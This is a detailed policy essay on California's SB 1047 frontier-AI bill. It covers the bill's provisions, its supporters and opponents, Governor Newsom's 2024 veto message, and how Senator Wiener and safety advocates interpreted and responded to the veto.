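# How AI safety advocates read Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and redesigned their bills

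## What was SB 1047, and who fought over it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. Before that, Wiener and the organisations behind SB 1047 had to work out whether Newsom had rejected the duties themselves or the way the bill determined who should bear them. The answer depends largely on what was in the bill, and accounts of that differ, partly because the legislature amended it ten times.

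### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, and this breadth makes it both useful and dangerous. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's second bill by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says such a model might help cure a disease or help design a pandemic.

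Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and gradually adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. It also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so several weeks is a better guess.

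Compute is only a proxy for the danger lawmakers cared about, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. The bill's first duties fell due at that stage, before there was a model to test. Models trained with more compute have also, on the whole, been more capable. The bill doesn't explicitly defend its threshold of 10^26, but it does include instructions for revising it. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency was to reset the threshold every year so that it caught models posing a significant risk, after considering how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause serious harm. So the drafters expected the initial threshold to change.

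They added a second test, a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, and a model had to meet both. The agency could change the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, which would rise only with inflation. A model that cost less than that to train from scratch was therefore not covered, however capable it was. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, later faulted the bill for relying on cost and computation. A company could also fall under the bill by retraining somebody else's covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

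### What the final text required

Every duty in the bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined by scale. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm of that size from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. Deepfakes and biased hiring software, the subjects of many other AI bills at the time, were far below this threshold.

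Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded and were running themselves. People arguing over open models often overlooked this limit.

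The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, and most of the other requirements depended on it. The company had to describe how it would test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would order a full shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it had done what it promised. It then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the document every year. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could request the unredacted version.

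A second group of duties applied before release, or before any use beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records good enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model at all. The bill set no numerical level for that risk. "Reasonable care" is a standard from negligence law, under which a company answers for carelessness and not for every bad outcome, and the bill listed four things for a court to weigh:

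- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

None of the four was conclusive, so a company could follow its own protocol to the letter and still lose.

The bill would also have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit report, and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm in one of four ways: a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its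 weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause such harm.

The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not prevent employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of unreasonable risk could concern any AI model, including those below the compute threshold, and "employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

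When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, SB 1047 would also have required the company renting out the computing cluster to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources they were using.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor, two academics appointed by the Assembly Speaker and two members appointed by the Senate Rules Committee. The board's power under the text was to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance, which covered updated thresholds, auditing rules and advice on preventing unreasonable risk. Press accounts described the board as overseeing the development of frontier models, but developers would not have needed its permission to train or release anything. A separate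 part of the bill planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups, if the legislature funded it.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue for damages, injunctions and civil penalties. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model whose compute cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. A developer that only skipped its audit faced an injunction but not these penalties. Cluster operators and auditors faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

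### Sponsors and supporters

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it and works with its author, the legislator, to pass it, though national newspapers often use "sponsor" for the legislator. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that had earlier collected 350 signatures from researchers, executives and engineers for a warning about existential risk from AI. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that the signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of two companies that the bill would have regulated. The others were Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, whose director, Teri Olle, presented the bill more as a check on the power of big technology companies than as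 a defence against catastrophe.

In his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily. In the same release Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said he wanted "legislation with real teeth". The two descriptions are just about compatible, because the testing and the published protocol resembled existing company practice, while the release ban, the audits and the Attorney General's lawsuits gave the bill its force. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had also written to state leaders in August with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio,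 Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it had no licensing regime.

### The opponents

Google opposed the bill, as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open-source software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. Eight technology and business groups, including the Bay Area Council and the R Street Institute, asked for a veto in a joint letter. Chamber of Progress announced the letter in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which also listed former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi among the critics.

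NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and argued that no amendment could fix this. That is a fair description of the bill, whose duties fell on whoever trained the model and began before anyone had used it. Whether this is a flaw depends on who is best placed to prevent a catastrophe. A law against misuse can punish a person who builds a weapon with a model's help, but punishment comes too late if there have already been mass casualties, and only the developer can test the model beforehand.

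Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, raised a more specific objection, telling Roll Call that a developer who had done all the proper safety tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm with it. His objection has some basis in the bill, which would have required developers to take reasonable care over "derivatives" as well as original models, and to describe in their protocols how they tested for the risks of later modification. A company that publishes its weights would have had to answer for changes it could neither see nor reverse. But Surman left out the standard of reasonable care, under which proper testing would have been the company's main defence.

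The most damaging opponents were probably Wiener's fellow Democrats. On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Such interventions in state politics are rare, Government Technology noted in *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The members wrote that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable risks such as misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. They also thought the science was not mature enough to support the law. Lofgren had made that point in more detail a week earlier, in a letter to Wiener that House Science Committee Democrats published. She argued that liability would depend on whether a model could cause a critical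 harm, yet developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm this.

This second complaint is harder to answer. It is weaker under the final text, which only required developers to "consider" federal and industry guidance. But the yearly audits were to begin in January 2026, and the state's binding rules for them were not due until January 2027. Its guidance on preventing unreasonable risk was due at the same time, so for a year auditors would have certified compliance with a standard nobody had yet defined.

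Four days after the joint letter, and after another round of amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. They credited Wiener with real improvements but still opposed the bill, saying it lacked an "evidentiary basis". They preferred to address biological and chemical weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They doubted that California could keep an open model out of the state once someone had released it elsewhere. Supporters had promoted the bill as applying to only a few giant firms, but Lofgren and Eshoo warned that those firms could end up steering the regulator. They said they would support the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting requirements, all of which later reappeared in SB 53.

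The sponsors answered that Congress had no standing to complain. In an open reply, *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, found it surprising that members "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" should try to obstruct a state that was acting. This answers the claim that states should wait for Washington well enough, but it doesn't address the claim that the tests did not exist.

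### The votes

Published tallies of the votes differ slightly. Wiener's office announced the Assembly result as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the final Senate vote as 29–9. The official bill history, which the tracking site FastDemocracy reproduces under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, has these figures:

| Date (2024) | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
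|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate, first passage | 32 | 1 |
| 28 August | Assembly, passage | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreement to the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Opposition grew as the bill advanced. Four committees passed it without a vote against, but it drew one no vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July and three in Appropriations on 15 August, the day of the congressional letter. Between May and August, no votes in the Senate rose from one to nine, even though amendments in between had made the bill more flexible. The bill still passed both houses comfortably, but overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, and its final Assembly vote was six short of that.

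## What did the veto message object to, and what did it leave alone?

The veto message is three pages long, and much of it has little to do with the provisions that lobbyists had fought over all summer. Newsom wrote about California's place in the industry (home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by his count), about other AI bills, and about work his agencies were already doing. His objections to SB 1047 are spread over a few paragraphs in the middle and run into one another. There are five of them:

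- The bill selected models by cost and number of computations, when the state could look at their actual risks.
- By leaving out smaller models, it could give the public a "false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.
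- It might not keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's two-sentence summary of the bill closely matches the opening of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzed the bill as it stood in March. Both mention "those providing the computing power to train such models", and both describe a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". The second description fits the March version, in which a Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' safety certifications, better than the final text, in which the board only approved regulations and guidance. The phrase may have been carried over from one official summary to the next, but it is a reason not to assume that every line of the message responds to the bill's final wording.

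### Cost, computation and actual risk

Newsom's first point was that the state could either set its threshold by cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Cost and compute did determine which developers had to run tests, but his description of the bill was inaccurate beyond that, because whether a developer could then release its model depended on the risk that remained.

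Earlier versions of the bill came closer to what Newsom wanted. The March version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if developers could reasonably expect it to do about as well on common benchmark tests as a model trained on that scale. It would therefore have covered models that were cheaper to train but similarly capable. It also exempted developers from most of the duties if they could reasonably rule out any "hazardous capability" in a model.

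Neither provision was in the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, explains why the exemption was removed. Developers had to claim it before training, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "catch-22" because developers would need a trained model to find out whether they qualified. The committee's staff also found the timing confusing and thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models altogether. The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to assess its risks. The bill that reached Newsom therefore relied more on cost and compute than the March version had, in part because judging a model's actual risks in advance had proved awkward.

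The warning about smaller models has more substance. According to the same analysis, the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold, so the bill would have covered no model that existed then. The staff thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They could imagine a later model of about 10^25 operations doing so as training data and model designs improved, and they noted that the European Union had set its threshold at 10^25. A specialised model, such as one trained mostly on biological data, might be dangerous at an even smaller size.

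Starting in 2027, the state could have lowered the compute threshold, but the separate cost test would have made this almost pointless. The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of about one dollar for 10^18 operations. At that price, training with 10^25 operations costs $10 million, so the model stays outside the law whatever compute threshold the state chooses. If the price halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and also fall outside the law. The committee's staff anticipated this, writing that the cost threshold "may need to be updated through legislative action".

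Taken at face value, the complaint about smaller models implies that the law should be wider. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) likewise faulted the bill for not being a "flexible, comprehensive solution". But Newsom ended his sentence about smaller models with a worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good, and a wider law would presumably have curtailed more of it. His preference for judging actual risks could make the law wider or narrower, since it would cover small dangerous models and exempt large harmless ones.

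### Where a system is used

Newsom's complaint about deployment points to a law that sets duties according to how a model is used. SB 1047 put the same duties on a large model's developer whether a company used the model to answer questions about shop opening hours or to help run a power grid. Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He wanted the law to consider where a system is deployed, what decisions it is involved in and what data it uses.

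Newsom was right that the bill mostly ignored these things. One small exception was that a developer carrying out a full shutdown had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill's duties applied to the model as a whole, not to individual functions, and a shop using a covered model to answer customers' questions would not have had to write a safety protocol.

A bigger problem with his three criteria is that a law based on them could easily fail to cover someone asking a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen. That person may be at home, making every decision themselves and giving the system no sensitive data. Yet mass-casualty weapons were first on the bill's list of critical harms. The criteria are better suited to biased loan decisions or leaked medical records, which SB 1047 left to other laws. For developers of large general models, a law based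 on these criteria would be narrower because it would exempt most everyday uses, even if it also covered some small systems in hospitals and banks.

The veto is consistent with the AI bills Newsom signed that month. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* contrasts the vetoed bill's "model-based approach" with the signed bills, which dealt mostly with how people use AI. The Office of the Governor announced 17 signed bills, though its list has 18. One set requirements for health insurers that use AI in deciding which treatments to cover. Another required health care providers to disclose when generative AI had written a message to a patient about clinical matters. Several dealt with sexual deepfakes and deceptive election material.

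Two of the 18 bills put duties on the companies that build AI systems. AB 2013 made developers post information about their training data, and SB 942 made them label AI-generated content and offer tools for detecting it. Newsom was evidently willing to regulate developers, at least by requiring disclosure.

### Evidence and adaptability

Newsom did not explain what he meant by an "empirical trajectory analysis". His office's announcement repeated the phrase to describe a study of frontier models and "their capabilities and attendant risks", so he presumably meant research into how quickly the models were improving and the dangers that came with that.

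SB 1047 had no such study behind it, and this weakness is clearest in its treatment of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute threshold for a new model. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Yet OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times fewer. The staff called this "a clear disconnect", and their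 remedy was to let the state revise both compute thresholds as evidence came in.

So Newsom had a stronger case that the numbers were guesswork than that the bill ignored science. He cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of evidence-based work. But the bill relied on the same institute. It would have required the state's auditing rules and its guidance on preventing unreasonable risk to be consistent with the institute's guidance. The bill would also have produced evidence, because developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

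Newsom didn't say how much evidence would be enough, or which provisions a trajectory analysis might change. He objected largely to passing the law before doing the study, so a bill with the same duties might have satisfied that objection a year later. In their 2025 analysis of SB 53, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that Newsom had stressed the "evidence dilemma". The term comes from the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which the staff quoted to explain that early measures may turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This fairly describes the veto message, in which Newsom refused both to wait for a catastrophe and to legislate without better evidence.

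Newsom called for adaptability but overlooked much of what the bill did to provide it. Each year, the Government Operations Agency would have had to reset the compute thresholds in line with technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and the Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the result. Developers would have had to consider new capabilities and industry practice in their yearly reviews of their safety protocols. Newsom mentioned the board but not its role in deciding which models the bill covered.

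The power to update the thresholds was limited, though. The original ones would have stayed in force until 2027, more than two years after the veto, and longer if the agency failed to act. The agency could not change the cost floor. Most importantly, it could only replace one quantity of computing power with another. If benchmarks or some other measure proved a better guide to danger, the legislature would have had to pass a new law. The agency could therefore have adjusted the thresholds as models grew larger, but could not have responded fully to a change in what made models dangerous. Newsom's remark about smaller, specialised models suggests he had this second kind of change in mind.

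### What Newsom conceded

Newsom conceded a lot to the bill's supporters in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting to protect the public. He wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted," and called for proactive guardrails and clear, enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors."

Newsom also rejected opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence and science. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told him that the bill would duplicate federal work, but he vetoed it without endorsing the principle behind that objection.

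It is hard to tell how much Newsom was offering with these concessions, because he didn't specify who was to do what. SB 1047 centred on a written safety protocol, but he didn't explain whether the protocols that "must be adopted" would be compulsory, or what they would contain. He was even vaguer about "bad actors", who could be companies that neglect safety or criminals who misuse a model. The first reading would mean he endorsed something like the bill's penalties, while the second would put him closer to NetChoice, the trade association that wanted the law to punish misuse and leave development alone.

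### What he left out

The words "liability", "audit" and "shutdown" do not appear in the message. Here is how Newsom treated the main parts of the bill:

| Part of SB 1047 | Newsom's treatment of it |
|---|---|
| Cost and compute thresholds | Objected to them |
| Written safety protocol | Agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" |
| Board of Frontier Models | Described it without criticism |
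| Duties on computing-cluster operators | Described them without criticism |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | No mention |
| Yearly independent audits | No mention |
| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | No mention |
| Reporting of safety incidents | No mention |
| Lawsuits by the Attorney General | No mention, unless "severe consequences" refers to them |
| Whistleblower protections | No mention |
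| CalCompute, the public computing cluster | No mention |

Newsom didn't list the audits, the liability or the shutdown duty among his reasons for the veto, but that doesn't show that he would have accepted them in a bill with a better threshold. His phrase "stringent standards" is partly a complaint about how heavy the duties were, though he didn't identify the ones he found too heavy. He may also have had reasons that he preferred not to put in writing.

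The same weekend he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a union-backed bill on driverless trucks. In that veto message he said he had offered several amendments and the other side had accepted none of them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The SB 1047 message has no such passage, so Wiener had no list of changes that would have won a signature. Anyone who wanted to satisfy Newsom by dropping audits or liability had to find a reason outside the message.

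### What Newsom said and did that September

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, the company's conference in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) quotes Newsom as worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify, had been among the bill's most anxious critics.

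The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) connected this remark directly with liability. Meta and startup founders had said they would stop building AI or leave the state if they faced civil liability for what other people did with their programs, and the newspaper reported that Newsom "echoed those concerns". That was the reporter's interpretation. In the words it quotes, Newsom talks about the open-source community and then says, "I'm processing that." The connection is still reasonable, because liability for other people's modifications was a large part of what the open-source developers feared.

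Newsom also worried about competition. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He told the audience that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and that some of the other AI bills before him were "more surgical". He had 38 AI bills on his desk, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). "I can't solve for everything," he said. "What can we solve for?" He suggested that people had probably exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight, but he was more concerned about the effect, over several years, of signing the wrong bills.

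The veto message uses the word "demonstrable" and calls AI a technology "still in its infancy". Both expressions had appeared in an August letter from eight California Democrats in Congress, quoted by Roll Call, although the letter applied "infancy" to the methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks. The expressions are common enough that Newsom may not have taken them from the letter.

Newsom's veto message does not mention the chilling effect or the open-source community. He complained instead that the bill left smaller models alone, which conflicts with his earlier worry, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. A law that covered smaller models would have reached more of the startups and open-source developers he had said he wanted to protect. He probably still thought the bill a burden on the industry and chose to justify the veto in terms of public safety, though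 he may have changed his mind in twelve days. By his own account, he was undecided for some time. At Dreamforce he had listened backstage while two leading figures in AI argued over whether he should sign, and he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this it depended on "who the last person on the call was".

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to assess generative AI's threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. Cal OES was already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy system. According to the Office of the Governor, Newsom told the agency to examine water systems in the coming year and communications soon after. Newsom took catastrophic risk seriously enough to have the state study it, but SB 896 did not require developers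 to do anything to prevent it.

The same announcement named three experts who would help the state design "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom promised to work with the legislature in its next session but set no deadline for the experts. Their assignment covered both the deployment of generative AI and the trajectory of frontier models, so it left open whether the next law should regulate the uses of AI or the companies that build it.

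## How did Senator Wiener and the safety groups read the veto?

Wiener and the bill's three sponsors responded on the day of the veto, and other supporters followed within days. Their next step depended on how they read the veto. If lobbyists had decided the matter, rewriting the bill to satisfy the veto message would not help, and the next bill would need fewer opponents or more powerful supporters. If Newsom had misunderstood the bill, they could try to correct him. If he meant what he wrote about wanting a law, it made sense to work with the experts he had just named. Supporters argued for all three views, and some held more than one.

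### The lobbying explanation

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the tech industry most directly. In the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she said the bill's failure showed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", which she said wanted to keep its profits and a "hands-off regulatory environment". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had not sponsored the bill, agreed, writing that "the governor listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world".

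Anthony Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) argued that the bill only held companies to safety testing they had already promised, so their "furious lobbying" could only mean that they wanted to "be accountable to no one". He claimed that the veto would encourage this attitude, but not quite that the lobbying caused the veto. His premise understates what the bill required. A company might intend to keep its promises and still object to the bill's yearly audits, its ban on releasing some models and the lawsuits it allowed the Attorney General to bring.

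Neither Olle nor Aguirre offered evidence about Newsom's own thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued that the veto message could not contain the real reason. Newsom had complained that the bill left out smaller models, but Mowshowitz thought that covering more models by lowering or removing the threshold would have made a veto even more likely. If he is right, Newsom did not veto the bill because it left out smaller models. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had said at Dreamforce that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which strengthens Mowshowitz's argument.

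But it eliminates only one reason. Mowshowitz listed three others that might explain the veto: worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. The first is a respectable reason for a veto, and Mowshowitz allowed that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quoted, did not allow for that and called Newsom a man with no principles, "in the pocket of lobbyists".

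Supporters had lobbied hard too. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, reports that more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, and that several large unions and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies backed it. So the accusation must be that the industry's pressure counted for more, perhaps because of its money. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, was still saying this a year later, when Newsom had to decide on SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes his remark to the Sacramento Bee: "He needs money from the tech industry. That's really the equation."

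Opinion polls partly support the accusation, since a governor following the public would probably have signed. The best evidence is a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favoured regulation but worked out the wording with Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the bill. The survey found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. The bill's sponsors cited higher support, 77 percent of California voters and 80 percent nationally. Mowshowitz conceded that most voters had thought little about the subject. If so, Newsom risked little by defying them. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice.

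All this makes it likely that the veto message left out something important, but it does not establish what. Eight members of Congress from Newsom's own party had asked for the veto, and he had said publicly that he feared for California's lead in AI. Either their request or that fear could have been enough to make him veto the bill without any lobbying from Meta or Google.

### Arguing with the reasons themselves

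Wiener mostly treated the veto message as Newsom's actual reasoning and attacked it. In his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom was arguing that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the risks were urgent but called for caution.

The first half of this criticism is clever but not quite fair. Newsom objected to using cost and compute to decide which systems to regulate. If they are poor guides to danger, a law that relies on them will burden some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, so he could consistently complain of both. Similarly, a speed limit based on the price of the car would be too strict for some drivers and too lenient for others. The veto message is inconsistent, however, with what Newsom had said at Dreamforce.

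Wiener was also scornful of the complaint about evidence. He said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped craft the bill, and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it had no empirical basis. Their involvement is not evidence for the bill's numbers, such as the fine-tuning threshold that the Assembly committee's staff had doubted, so Newsom's criticism stands on that point.

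Mowshowitz replied to the veto message line by line. Newsom had written that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mowshowitz answered that it "does not restrict functions at all" and was concerned with whether a model was safe to release. He argued that rules written function by function are the kind that burden basic functions.

He argues, roughly, that the most capable models should be regulated because a sufficiently general model can do almost any task, so a developer cannot release it for the harmless ones alone. After release, the developer has limited control over how people use it, and none if the weights are public, because hackers, terrorists and hostile states will ignore a list of forbidden uses. Nobody can then recall the model or undo the damage. He concludes that only the developer can prevent the harm without massive intrusions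 into everyone else's lives, and that it has to act before release.

That is a strong argument for putting duties on developers. To justify choosing those developers by cost and compute, Mowshowitz also pointed out that SB 1047 was concerned with whether a model enabled harm that people could not otherwise have done. The largest models are the most likely to do that. Piper mentioned that a high threshold also keeps barriers low for startups.

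Ashwinee Panda, another commenter whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought Newsom "remarkably prescient" about small models. Developers can cheaply pass on many of a large model's abilities through distillation, which trains a small model on the large one's outputs. Mowshowitz replied that a law based on the danger of small models would end up holding every model to an absolute standard, whether or not it increased the risk. Even if that prediction about lawmakers is right, distilled models would be no safer. A defender of the threshold could add that dangerous abilities would still appear first in the largest models, where testing would reveal them. That would give some warning but would not stop developers from distilling those abilities into small models.

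Mowshowitz also made the bill sound gentler than it was. He described it as mostly requiring a company to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". His description makes a veto look baffling because it leaves out the duty to take reasonable care, which many developers feared.

He made a stronger case against the alternative, regulating AI by use. He predicted that it would produce an ever-growing list of things that anyone deploying a model must prevent or ensure, and that small businesses and academics, whom SB 1047 left alone, would suffer most. His example was the European Union's AI Act. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, was even more worried. He pointed out that an executive order from Newsom already required would-be state contractors in California to document all their uses of generative AI. The economist Samuel Hammond thought the bill's opponents would "regret not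 accepting the narrow approach when they had the chance".

Mowshowitz had one piece of quantitative evidence that fears for the industry were exaggerated. On the day of Newsom's Dreamforce remarks, the odds on the betting site Polymarket that the bill would become law fell from 46 to 20 percent, yet he saw no corresponding move in the shares of the big AI companies or the chipmaker Nvidia. Those shares also moved little on the first trading day after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to cripple AI development. It is weaker evidence about unlisted startups and open-source developers, because the bill could have hurt them without visibly affecting Nvidia's share price.

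### An invitation to try again

In the same press release in which he called the veto message absurd, Wiener welcomed part of it. He was "glad to see the Governor agree" that AI's dangers were real and that the state had a role in reducing them. He promised to engage with the governor's expert group in the next session so that the state could act "before a catastrophe occurs".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was warmer still. He called the bill a promising but imperfect first step, and considered its core to be the requirement that developers write safety and security policies for their most powerful models, with some way of checking that they followed them. He wrote that any flourishing AI industry would need rules of this kind, and that it was "welcome news that Governor Newsom shares this view". Anthropic would spend the next year looking for a consensus. The core Clark described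 included neither liability nor a shutdown duty, and it was close to what Wiener proposed the following summer.

Mowshowitz thought Clark was being diplomatic, and that this was right for someone in his position. He agreed that Newsom was "clearly down for regulating AI", but saw this as only partly good news because he expected the wrong sort of regulation. Still, he could imagine Newsom changing his mind if a new generation of models alarmed him, an incident changed the politics, or his advisers recognized the drawbacks of use-based rules.

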